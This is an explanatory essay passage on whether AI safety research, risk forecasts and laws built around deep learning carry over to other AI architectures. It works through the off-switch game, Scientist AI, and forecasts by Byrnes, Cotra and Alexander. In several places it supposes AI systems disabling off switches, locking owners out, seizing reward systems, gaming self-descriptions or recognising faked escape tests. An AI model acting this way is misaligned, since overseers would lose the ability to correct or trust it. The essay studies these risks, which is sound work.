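These figures are useful and harmless as answers to an engineer's questions. A programmer can turn the world model into an agent with a few lines of code that score each action and carry out the highest-scoring one. If the score is the chance that the light is off, the agent disconnects the sensor, leaving a one-in-three chance that the boiler is at a dangerous pressure. If the score is the chance that the pressure is safe, it opens the valve. Both agents use the same predictions, so nobody could tell from the world model alone which agent it would become.

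Monte Carlo AIXI and AXIOM both have a planner and a planning score from the start, and AXIOM's results in the game Cross show how much that score matters. The player earns a point for crossing a busy road and loses one for each collision with a car. AXIOM averaged −68 points, compared with −7 when the information term was removed from its planning score. Early collisions are informative, so the full version chose to have more of them, while the other version stopped trying to cross after a few. A far more capable planner that valued information in the same way might choose to run some harmful experiments in the real world.

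Both agents are uncertain about what will bring reward. But neither can represent the possibility that the reward differs from what people want, so neither has a reason to defer to people.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the agent uncertain about its goal as well. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what benefits a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once (which includes disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

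Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the owner would be glad, which is worth 10 points, and a 20 per cent chance that the papers are precious, in which case throwing them out is worth minus 20. The owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off only if the papers are precious. Switching it off is worth 0 points in either case.

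- Throw the papers out now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Announce the plan and wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner will use it only when the plan is a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always chooses correctly, waiting for the owner's decision is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could either help or do harm.

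The advantage depends on the robot treating the owner's decision as information. If the robot expected the switch to go off at random 20 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

Real owners also make mistakes. If the owner makes the right choice with probability q, waiting is worth 12q − 4, which is better than acting at once only if q is more than two thirds. Acting without waiting can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

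Their own analysis of human error assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people's mistakes follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a person with limited reasoning ability who sends the machine signals about their preferences. They also found that the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, though the example of the careless owner shows that uncertainty is not sufficient.

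### When the uncertainty is wrong or runs out

A robot becomes less uncertain as it learns about its owner. Suppose that after some years it puts the chance that the papers are precious at 1 per cent. Acting at once is now worth 9.7 and waiting for an owner who always chooses correctly is worth 9.9, so the incentive to wait has fallen from 4 points to 0.2. If the owner makes the wrong choice more than about 2 per cent of the time, the robot has no incentive to wait.

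This does little harm if the robot has learned correctly, because the owner would rarely need to stop it. The danger is that a bad prior can make a robot just as confident of something false. Suppose the designers' prior gives only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone could treasure old papers, and the robot expects its owner to press the wrong button 5 per cent of the time. When the owner presses the switch, the robot uses Bayes' theorem to raise its estimate of the chance that the papers are precious to about one in 50,000, and concludes that the owner almost certainly made a mistake. Next time, it has a reason to disable the switch before the owner can press it.

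Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain about everything. A household robot that asked before moving every cup would be safe, but few people would keep it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to the robot.

A prior over preferences is easier to get right than a fixed goal, because the prior only has to give the correct goal a reasonable probability and the system can learn the rest. But the designers still have to consider a wide enough range of goals to include the correct one, and nobody knows how to check that they have.

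The model also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. For example, it might lock the owner out of the room and read the papers. If it wrongly expected to learn more from the papers than from the owner, its uncertainty would give it a reason to escape oversight.

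*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions, in each of which the agent either acts alone or asks. The incentive to ask comes from rewards the agent learns, not from built-in uncertainty about preferences. This approach could therefore apply to agents without an explicit prior, but it makes their deference depend on what they learned in training.

### Scientist AI

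Another proposal is to build AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, argues for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data. The other answers questions by weighing those theories, so its answers reflect how uncertain the theories are. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people, because Bengio and his co-authors think those kinds of training could lead to agents with dangerous goals.

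They hope such a system could speed up research and also act as a guardrail on AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent. A theory with a 90 per cent weight predicts no harm, and a theory with a 10 per cent weight predicts a 20 per cent chance of harm. The combined estimate is 2 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the theory with the most weight would have allowed it.

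Bengio and his co-authors want Scientist AI to use large neural networks for inference, because exact calculation is infeasible. If the plan works, it would produce a deep-learning system with no goals, whereas AXIOM is an agent with no neural network.

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world if people act on them. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 90 per cent chance, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it announces 5 per cent, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. If developers rewarded the system for the accuracy of published forecasts, training could favour answers that make events easier to predict, whatever the effect on people. Developers could reduce this problem by training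 only on events that the system's answers could not have influenced, such as past events it has not seen.

Training might also produce planning that nobody intended. Inventing good theories requires choosing which ideas to pursue, and Byrnes gave up on the idea of an AGI without reward for roughly this reason. A system that only plans which calculation to do next has a much narrower goal than one that plans to change the world. But more computing power would help with its calculations too, if it could get any.

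The simplest way to make a predictor dangerous is to put it, unchanged, in a program that acts on its predictions. A criminal could write a program that uses the predictor to find which of a thousand emails would be most likely to persuade a bank employee to reveal a password, sends that email, adds the reply to the data and repeats the process. The program and the predictor together are an agent, and a more accurate predictor would make the agent more capable. Honest companies would also build such programs because, as Byrnes said in reply to Hawkins, people want machines that get things done.

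The developers could add a guardrail that refuses any question whose answer would probably lead to harm. They could also keep the system on their own computers and watch for people using it in loops. Neither measure would work against someone who had stolen a copy and could remove the guardrail.

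## How likely other architectures are, and what risk estimates leave out

Brain-inspired, symbolic and probabilistic systems could all become dangerous if someone made them general and gave them goals, but so far they are all narrow. How much they add to the total risk depends on how likely one of them is to become an AGI, and on whether published estimates of AI risk already include that possibility.

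### The case that deep networks are a poor basis for AGI

If deep networks can't become AGI, any AGI will have to come from another architecture. Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that deep networks are poor candidates because of how they connect to the world and how they learn.

A network's input and output layers have a fixed form, and a developer who changes them has to retrain the network more or less from scratch. Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist in Paris, infers that the film plot in which an AI escapes and connects to systems it was never meant to reach is "absolutely impossible". This doesn't follow, because a language model's output is text, which can include commands for any computer that accepts them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without a new output layer.

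Gradient descent also needs a score whose slope the computer can calculate. Sublime points out that such a score is hard to write when nobody knows the best move in a game or the best answer to a question. Reinforcement learning avoids much of this difficulty because its reward can be as simple as a win or a loss. AlphaGo Zero, one of Sublime's examples, became better at Go than any human by playing millions of games against itself.

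Sublime's remaining argument is that training has diminishing returns. He defines a quantity, L, for how far a network's ability extends beyond its training examples. L is zero if the network handles only what it has already seen. He states that for a fixed design and problem, L falls towards zero as the number of examples grows, so repeated training can't produce an intelligence explosion. He gives no proof, and L could reach zero because the examples already cover the whole problem. A network trained on the right move in every possible chess position would have nothing left to generalise to, but it would play perfectly. The argument also assumes a fixed design, whereas developers build larger networks.

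His evidence comes from 2023 models. He treats the existence of separate systems for games, pictures and conversation as proof that none is general. GPT-6 Astra, which holds conversations and writes programs, has since scored 63 per cent on a set of unfamiliar games with unstated rules.

Sublime concludes that the danger lies in the weaknesses and misuse of current systems. He mentions faked videos, unreliable answers in health care, AI systems trading against each other in financial markets, and people losing basic skills they have handed over to machines. People could probably recover from most of these harms. But the conclusion covers only deep networks, because Sublime doesn't argue that AGI is impossible. He complains that networks can't learn symbolically, which suggests he would expect more from a design that could. If he were right, the risk from AGI would come from other designs,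 and probably later.

### Forecasts of another kind of AGI

Most forecasters think he is wrong. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the argument about the 1879 chapter, wrote the question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* for the forecasting site Metaculus. Around October 2024 the median answer of 267 forecasters was 95 per cent. The mean was 84.8 per cent, because a minority gave much lower figures. The mean therefore leaves about 15 per cent for everything else, three times as much as the median does. A hybrid system might also count as "based on" deep learning, so the 95 per cent may include some probability of hybrids.

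Byrnes, one of the dissenters, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the method that replaces language models will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between about 2030 and 2050. He thinks 2030 is possible because language models went from nothing to GPT-4 in the five years after 2018, and a new method wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build giant data centres or train a workforce. Deep learning itself was a minor field as recently as 2012. He thinks 2050 is possible because some simple ideas take a very long time to find, and he doubts that anyone is close enough to succeed within five years.

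These are one researcher's judgements, as he says himself, and they concern brain-like AGI in particular. A reader who criticised the post at length did not think brain-like AGI was the most likely kind, even if AGI turns out to be very different from a language model.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that needing a "new paradigm" wouldn't by itself make AGI far off, though many people say it does. He tries to calculate the wait for AGI instead of guessing it. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's language models. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer.

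He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. Alexander gives only the results, but a simple formula reproduces them. Suppose that the last breakthrough of a given size happened T years ago, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point between that breakthrough and the next. Then

P(no new breakthrough within t years) = T / (T + t)

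The formula gives one half when t = T, and three quarters when t is a third of T. The transformer design appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally large advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes T 16 years and gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance that size within a little over five years. He notes that people who expect language models to become AGI think that will take about as long.

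The result depends heavily on which past events count. *AGI Predictions*, a 2020 forum post that collected readers' forecasts, included a question about insights as important as deep learning, and a commenter asked for a typical example. Alexander's list ends in 2024 with chain of thought. If that was as big a step as deep learning, T is two years, and there is a 25 per cent chance of another such step within eight months. If the relevant event is the multi-layer network, which he dates to 1967, T is 59 years, and the same 25 per cent chance is spread over nearly 20 years. An AGI with no deep network would branch off before 2010 on Alexander's tree, so the longer figure may be the better guide to such a system.

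The formula also leaves out the state of research. In 2009 it would have given deep learning about a 2 per cent chance of arriving within a year. One objection is that the easiest discoveries come first, which would make the next one slower. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers over time, which roughly cancels this effect. He expects AI's rapid growth, and later help from AI systems themselves, to bring the next breakthrough sooner than the formula predicts.

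Even if the 25 per cent is right, the chance of AGI without deep networks is lower, because the next great advance might be another kind of deep network or might be useful without leading to AGI. If a third of such advances led away from deep networks, and half of those soon produced an AGI, the chance within about five years would be roughly 4 per cent.

A new method would also need time to mature. Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, a 2021 post, Byrnes started from the seven years between the breakthrough image network AlexNet and the language model GPT-2, then shortened the estimate to between three and six years because the chips, software, money and expertise would already exist.

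### Where the money is going

In 2026 investors are backing several researchers who doubt that scaling up language models will be enough. The news outlet Transformer describes these bets as worth billions. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever says the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is now back in an age of research, with bigger computers.

Most of this money is still going to deep learning. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs is building world models out of deep networks. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would build very large models that simulate the world. Most of the other new companies that want to move beyond language models are working on world models or reinforcement learning, which today usually use deep networks too. At least one company won't say what it is doing.

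These researchers mainly want machines that learn from less experience. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. If a deep network learned as quickly as the teenager, that would be a great advance without a change of architecture.

The non-deep projects are at a much earlier stage. AXIOM plays small video games, Monty recognises household objects, and the case for Hyperon still depends mainly on its design. If AGI needs enormous computing power, investment patterns support the forecasters who put the likelihood of deep learning at 85 or 95 per cent.

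Low investment is much weaker evidence that a breakthrough is far off if Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would need little computing power. He expects such a method to look like probabilistic programming does today until shortly before it produces a superintelligence. It would do well on a few benchmarks and have a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters, but otherwise attract little attention. On that view, investment would be low whether or not the breakthrough was near.

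### Whether deep learning gets there first

Other designs may arrive too late to matter. Transformer notes that language models might reach AGI before any of them mature. Alexander argues that AI companies won't risk much on a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try the proposals they already have. He expects progress to then continue from where language models left off, at about the same speed.

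If so, the successor would come from the same few companies and run in the same data centres. In Byrnes's picture, by contrast, a small group with a handful of chips makes the discovery.

Alexander assumes that one of the existing proposals will work and that it will improve with scale as language models did. Earlier pauses lasted much longer than a few months. On his own list, 43 years separate the multi-layer network from modern deep learning. Today's companies have far more money and researchers than anyone had then, so such a long gap is less likely now, but still possible.

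Language models might also discover the successor themselves. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects them to help with research only as existing software tools do. He thinks that even if they made the discovery alone, the dangerous period would begin after it. He regards the period before the discovery as a smaller problem, which most safety researchers already work on.

His prediction about research help depends on his belief that language models will never become autonomous researchers, for which he gives no argument. The other answer is stronger, because if a deep network invented a brain-like AGI, people would still face a brain-like AGI, and what they had learned about controlling language models might not apply to it.

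### What the estimates assume about architecture

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree, when asked directly, that methods might change before then, but answer every other question as though they won't. He scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, before finding one that did not depend on this assumption.

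This impression of what researchers work on is not based on a survey. A researcher who studies only language models could still give a risk estimate that covers every kind of AGI. Whether a particular estimate is too narrow depends on how its author reached it.

The large surveys on timing ask about AI in general terms. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers asked experts by what year "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of existing. The question names no architecture, so an expert who expected AGI to come from symbolic AI could answer it too. Half of the respondents gave a year before 2040 for the 50 per cent chance.

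*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise defines AGI by measurable performance on tasks. It reports a median forecast of 2047 in the latest large expert survey, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. It also describes forecasts that extrapolate from chips, spending and the computation used in training. These forecasts do depend on a method that improves with scale.

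The best-known forecast of that kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes computation as the key bottleneck in her method.

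Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra used several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that her starting figures assumed the machine-learning architectures of 2020. According to a summary by CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, she gave 65 per cent of the weight to three neural-network anchors, which differ in the length of the task the system has to learn from. A system such as AXIOM, which learns quickly without a neural network, fits none of the three.

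Cotra did leave some room for surprises. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her distinction between steady progress in algorithms and a "breakthrough" that makes an impossibly large training run feasible. She based the rate of steady progress mainly on image-recognition networks, where the computation needed to reach the same performance halved every 16 months. She also cited software for mixed integer programming, a standard kind of planning problem, which doubled in speed about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. That software contains no deep network, so rapid improvement is not unique to deep learning.

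Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, which now looks too late. According to the retrospective, her forecast and a later version of her model both used a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year for the effective computation available for training, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Putting the measured rate into the later version gives 2030. Faster progress in deep learning than she expected explains the error, without any new paradigm. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at the time that her date was too late because either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would find something else. So far the evidence supports only the first possibility.

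The chance that another method produces AGI still affects the chance that AGI arrives by a given date. Suppose there is a 65 per cent chance that deep learning produces AGI by 2070, and an independent 20 per cent chance that another method does. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.35 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. A forecast based only on deep learning would be seven percentage points too low.

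Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand their strategic situation, however they are built, so a symbolic planner could qualify. One of his premises, as *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* summarises it, is that the default way of building such systems would probably make them seek power in unintended ways. Readers today will naturally judge that premise by thinking about how deep networks are trained. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, explicitly assumes that developers use modern deep learning when he says that misaligned systems are easier to create than aligned ones.

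Carlsmith's final estimate is above 10 per cent. Reviewers who used the same framework gave estimates up to a million times apart, so most of the uncertainty comes from sources other than the choice of architecture.

### How one estimate reached 6 per cent

That summary of Carlsmith comes from an entry to a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest. The entrants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, defining AGI as AI that can readily do every economically valuable mental task as well as a professional. The definition doesn't specify an architecture, but the calculation combines figures that cover different things.

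The entrants started with two forecasts from Metaculus. One gave a 38 per cent chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. The other gave a 46 per cent chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened. Together these give about 17 per cent. The entrants then divided by 65 per cent, the chance of AGI by 2070 that they took from Cotra's model:

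17% / 65% = 26%

They also estimated that in 22 per cent of such catastrophes, people would lose control of an AGI and could never recover, which gives a probability of 5.7 per cent. Another 23 per cent would be permanent without any loss of control, which gives 6.0 per cent. These include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that people cause with the help of AI they control.

The 17 per cent covers catastrophes from AI of every kind, but the 65 per cent comes mainly from a model of neural networks. If other methods raised the chance of AGI by 2070 to 80 per cent, the first result would fall to 21 per cent and the risk from loss of control to 4.7 per cent. Leaving out other architectures made this estimate too high, because it meant dividing the same probability of catastrophe by too low a probability of AGI.

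The other figure, 6.0 per cent, depends less on how a machine acquires goals. A symbolic or probabilistic system with no goals could still help someone design a virus if it contained enough biological knowledge.

### Byrnes and the lifetime anchor

Byrnes's most detailed criticism concerns an anchor that Cotra almost set aside, which is based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. That much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra assumed that computers would learn less efficiently than brains and multiplied the total by around 1,000, which raises the cost to about $10 billion at the same prices.

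She gave this anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, partly because it did not fit what researchers knew about the size and training needs of deep networks, and partly because it implied people could have trained a transformative system years earlier. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes answers that a fundamentally different learning algorithm need not follow the same patterns as deep networks, and that people could not have used such an algorithm before finding it.

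He also rejects the factor of 1,000. Part of Cotra's case for it was that deep networks need far more data than people do, but he argues that an algorithm like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain. She also argued that human inventions are usually less efficient than their biological counterparts. Byrnes replies that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because the figure of 10¹⁵ already translates neural activity into computer operations. On his rough numbers, a computer doing that many operations would use 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as a brain. Multiplying by another thousand would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense for the same calculation.

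He thinks the factor could even be well below one. For example, a circuit in the brain might use 30 neurons to produce a steady rhythm. Simulating every neuron and connection would be slow, but a programmer who understood the circuit could replace it with a single line of code for a sine wave.

Byrnes concludes that, once somebody understands the brain's method, there is more than a 25 per cent chance that industrial-scale systems would be less than ten years away and would cost under $10 million to train. He assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is very different from a deep network, that people could understand it, and that someone will eventually find it. A commenter objected that the conclusion rests almost entirely on these assumptions, and Byrnes agreed that he was arguing only for what would follow from them. If the algorithm is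 too tangled for people to design, engineers might have to find one by automated search, and its computing needs would be much harder to predict.

Cotra had explicitly rejected assumptions of this kind, so the dispute is about premises, not her arithmetic. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times the 10²⁴ operations of the lifetime anchor. If Byrnes's assumptions hold, hardware stopped being the obstacle years ago, and no forecast based on trends in chips and spending can show when someone will have the missing idea.

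### A worked sum

An invented example shows how much risk a narrow estimate could leave out. Suppose AGI arrives, and the first one has an 85 per cent chance of being a deep network (close to the Metaculus mean), a 10 per cent chance of being a hybrid and a 5 per cent chance of being any other design. Suppose also that the risk of existential catastrophe is 10 per cent for a deep network or a hybrid, and 30 per cent for the other designs.

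| First AGI | Chance of being first | Risk if it is first | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 85% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Other design | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.0% |

Counting only deep networks would give an estimate of 8.5 per cent, which leaves out 2.5 points, almost a quarter of the 11 per cent total. Applying the 10 per cent risk, worked out from evidence about deep networks, to every AGI would leave the estimate only one point too low.

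The 30 per cent is closer to Byrnes's pessimistic view than to Hawkins's optimistic one. A person who expected readable symbolic systems to be much safer might replace it with 2 per cent, which would lower the total to 9.6 per cent. That is below the 10 per cent for deep networks alone, so including other designs doesn't always raise an estimate. The total also depends on each design's chance of being first. If other designs had a 50 per cent chance, hybrids 10 per cent and deep networks 40 per cent, the original risks would give a total of 20 per cent.

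A risk estimate is not too narrow if it already covers any AGI. If a forecaster considered every design and reached 11 per cent, adding another 2.5 points for non-deep systems would count those systems twice. To check whether an estimate is general, one can ask the forecaster whether it would change if they learned that the first AGI contained no deep network. The estimate is general if they would keep the same figure because their reasons concern goals and power, but it depends on deep learning if they would have to start again. A forecaster whose figure would rise or fall may have already averaged over the possibilities, in which case the estimate also covers any AGI.

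### Risk after a safe first AGI

The sum covers only the first AGI, and a different design that arrives later could still cause a catastrophe. In the example, there is a 76.5 per cent chance that the first AGI is a deep network and causes no catastrophe. Suppose that in 30 per cent of those cases someone later builds a more capable AGI without deep networks, and that this AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That adds about 6.9 percentage points and raises the total to almost 18 per cent.

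The added risk depends on how much the first AGIs change the world. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses "free energy" to mean opportunities an AI could use to gain power, such as badly secured computers, profitable investments nobody has made and people who are easy to manipulate. Paul Christiano has suggested that aligned AI systems could use up these opportunities first, leaving little for a dangerous later system. If they made the world secure enough to cut the later system's risk to 5 per cent, the added risk would be only 1.1 percentage points.

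Byrnes doubts that weaker AGIs could use up the opportunities open to a superintelligence before it appears. He imagines a world where AGIs of ordinary human ability have been widespread for five years when a superintelligence arrives. It might easily see opportunities that the weaker systems had missed. He thinks dividing progress into three or five steps would not help either, because at least one step would still be large enough for the new system to overpower everything before it.

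The argument relies on his view that the new method would improve very quickly. If each generation were only slightly more capable than the last, earlier systems could find most of the weaknesses that the next one might exploit. Later deep networks could pose the same threat as a later system of another kind, but developers would at least have studied earlier deep networks. A brain-like AGI that appeared after ten safe years of language models might have motives that experience with those models had not prepared anyone to detect.

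## Safety methods and laws designed around deep learning

Most safety research and most new AI laws are designed with language models in mind. If the first dangerous AGI works differently, this research and these laws will help only as far as they don't depend on how language models work.

The computer scientist Jon Gauthier raised this problem in 2018 by comparing AI to city transport. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 horses, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Cars then solved that problem but introduced exhaust fumes and drunk driving, which Gauthier thinks nobody in the horse era could have foreseen. Collisions remained a danger, but traffic lights and airbags have little in common with the ways people dealt with runaway horses.

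Gauthier listed features of machine learning that he expected mostly to become obsolete within decades, including learning by gradient descent and finishing a system's training before releasing it. If they do become obsolete, safety work that assumes them might solve problems that no longer exist, or offer solutions that no longer fit. So far his prediction has not come true, since developers still train the leading systems of 2026 by gradient descent.

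People who read a draft replied that some research would transfer, and Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical parts. A forum post, *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, gives an example from physics. In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies that some quantity stays constant. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws don't change over time. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle also holds in quantum mechanics.

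At least one principle of AI safety applies to very different kinds of systems. A strong search will find the gaps in whatever measure people give it, as happened with Sims's falling creatures in 1994 and happens with language models now. But engineers also need working safeguards, and each of today's safeguards depends on particular features of the system.

### Reading internal features

Researchers can record the activity of a network's units as it processes many inputs, and look for patterns that appear whenever a certain subject comes up. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. If they found a pattern that reliably occurred when the network was deceiving a user, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever it appeared. The method works only if researchers can record and alter the system's activity, and if each concept keeps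 the same pattern over time.

The forum post presents this research as a warning. Chris Olah's team did impressive work on networks that recognise images, then had to start almost from scratch when transformers took over. This is an outsider's impression, and some skills presumably transferred, as the post acknowledges. But both kinds of network were deep and learned by gradient descent, so a change to another kind of learner would probably set the research back further.

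Because a brain-like AGI would be software, researchers could record everything inside it and look for patterns in much the same way. But Byrnes expects such a system to keep learning after its developers have tested it. If its patterns shifted as it learned, a detector built to find a particular thought might later miss it.

People need these tools less for a system whose parts already have labels. For example, an engineer can look up the component in which AXIOM records what happens when a ball reaches the bottom of the screen. People still need the tools for programs produced by a search and for very large probabilistic models, but methods designed for layers of units may not work on either.

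### Monitoring written reasoning

A monitor can read a language model's reasoning because the model learned from human text and works through problems in words. Byrnes's planner would represent possible outcomes as patterns of activity rather than words. Developers could teach it to describe its thoughts, but its judge would score those descriptions like any other action, so it might learn to produce whatever descriptions its developers liked.

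A probabilistic planner can leave a record of why it chose an action, in a form that needs no further interpretation. Suppose that AXIOM, in its road-crossing game, predicts that crossing now will lose half a point and yield 8 units of information. Its planning score counts a tenth of the information, so crossing scores −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. Waiting scores 0, so the agent crosses. An engineer who logged the two parts separately would see that it crossed for the information despite an expected loss of points. Such a log would be less useful for Monte Carlo AIXI, whose predictions are unlabeled strings of bits.

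### Human feedback

Training on human feedback works on language models partly because the models can already do many things, and people's ratings only change which ones they do. Michael Cohen, whose argument about agents taking over their own reward appeared earlier, made a similar point in a 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. He called chatbots weak reinforcement learners that get their strength from imitating human text.

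A brain-like AGI would have no such store of imitated behaviour. People's ratings might become its main source of goals, and it would plan how to get good ratings, possibly by taking control of the device that delivers them. Human feedback would therefore be easy to apply to this design but more dangerous than with language models.

Engineers can adjust a hand-written planner through ratings only by using them to rewrite its objective. A Bayesian system can treat each rating as evidence about what a person wants, as the robot in the off-switch game does with its owner's decision. Learning from ratings therefore suits Bayesian systems well, although a bad prior would still lead them to draw wrong conclusions from the ratings.

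People also can't reliably rate work they don't understand. One proposed solution is scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Cohen thinks this would fail with capable reinforcement learners, because the strongest AI could seize control of the reward system and give every overseer the maximum reward, so the overseers would gain by doing nothing. He is far more hopeful about chains of AIs that imitate people, because a better imitator would only resemble a person more closely, and the chain would behave like a human organisation. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would not be an imitator, so Cohen's objection would apply to it.

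### Capability tests and audits

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* discusses how to design tests "to measure an LLM's capabilities". Its gold standard for testing science assistants is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the AI's help. This method would work for any system that can answer people's questions, regardless of its internal design. Testers would need quite different tasks for a system like AXIOM, which takes in images and produces game moves.

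A test result is useful only while it remains true. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines asking a new brain-like AGI about cryptocurrency, which its training did not cover. It might fail, then spend a day reading and experimenting, and end up understanding the subject better than any human expert. A test of how quickly it learns would be more informative than a test of what it knows.

A program searcher's ability depends on how long it runs. AlexNot spent 30 seconds on each puzzle. In 30 days it could do 86,400 times as much work. If it simply tried programs in order of length, it would reach programs only about 16 bits longer, but a guided search might get much further. Testers would have to report how much computation they allowed, and their result would not apply to anyone who used more.

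Testing whether a system would try to escape human control is difficult for every architecture. Cohen points out that a system with a real opportunity to escape might succeed. Testers could fake the opportunity, but this works only until a system recognises that it is fake. He imagines hundreds of papers, over several years, showing that faked opportunities fool the best agents of the day, but these papers would give no assurance about the first agent to recognise the test.

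Outside audits depend least on architecture, because auditors mainly examine the developer. Under a new Illinois law, for example, they will check whether a company has followed its own published safety plan and whether it has put senior staff in charge. Auditors could make the same checks at a company that used no neural networks. But they would have trouble judging whether the plan was adequate if its author had only language models in mind and included no checks on what a system learned after testing.

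### What the laws cover

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy and works out from its input what to produce, whether that is a forecast, a piece of text, a suggestion or a decision. The definition does not require a neural network, so AXIOM and the Hanoi planner would both fit on a natural reading.

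The Act has further duties for general-purpose AI models. *Recital 100*, in the Act's preamble, defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of other developers' products. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", or learning to predict some parts of the data from others. The word "including" introduces this phrase, so it is an example and not a condition, and a symbolic or probabilistic AGI would therefore qualify. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

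The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to high-impact capabilities. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act therefore uses computation as a proxy for capability, but Osogami notes that other conditions can also trigger these duties.

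The stand-in works fairly well for language models because nearly all of them are transformers that differ mainly in size and training data. A common rule of thumb is

training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of words or word fragments in the training data.

Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion word fragments, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

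It is unclear how the rule applies to other designs. AlexNot does its computing when it is given a puzzle, so its training compute would stay near zero however many chips it ran on. A program that manipulates symbols also performs many whole-number operations, which a count of floating-point operations leaves out.

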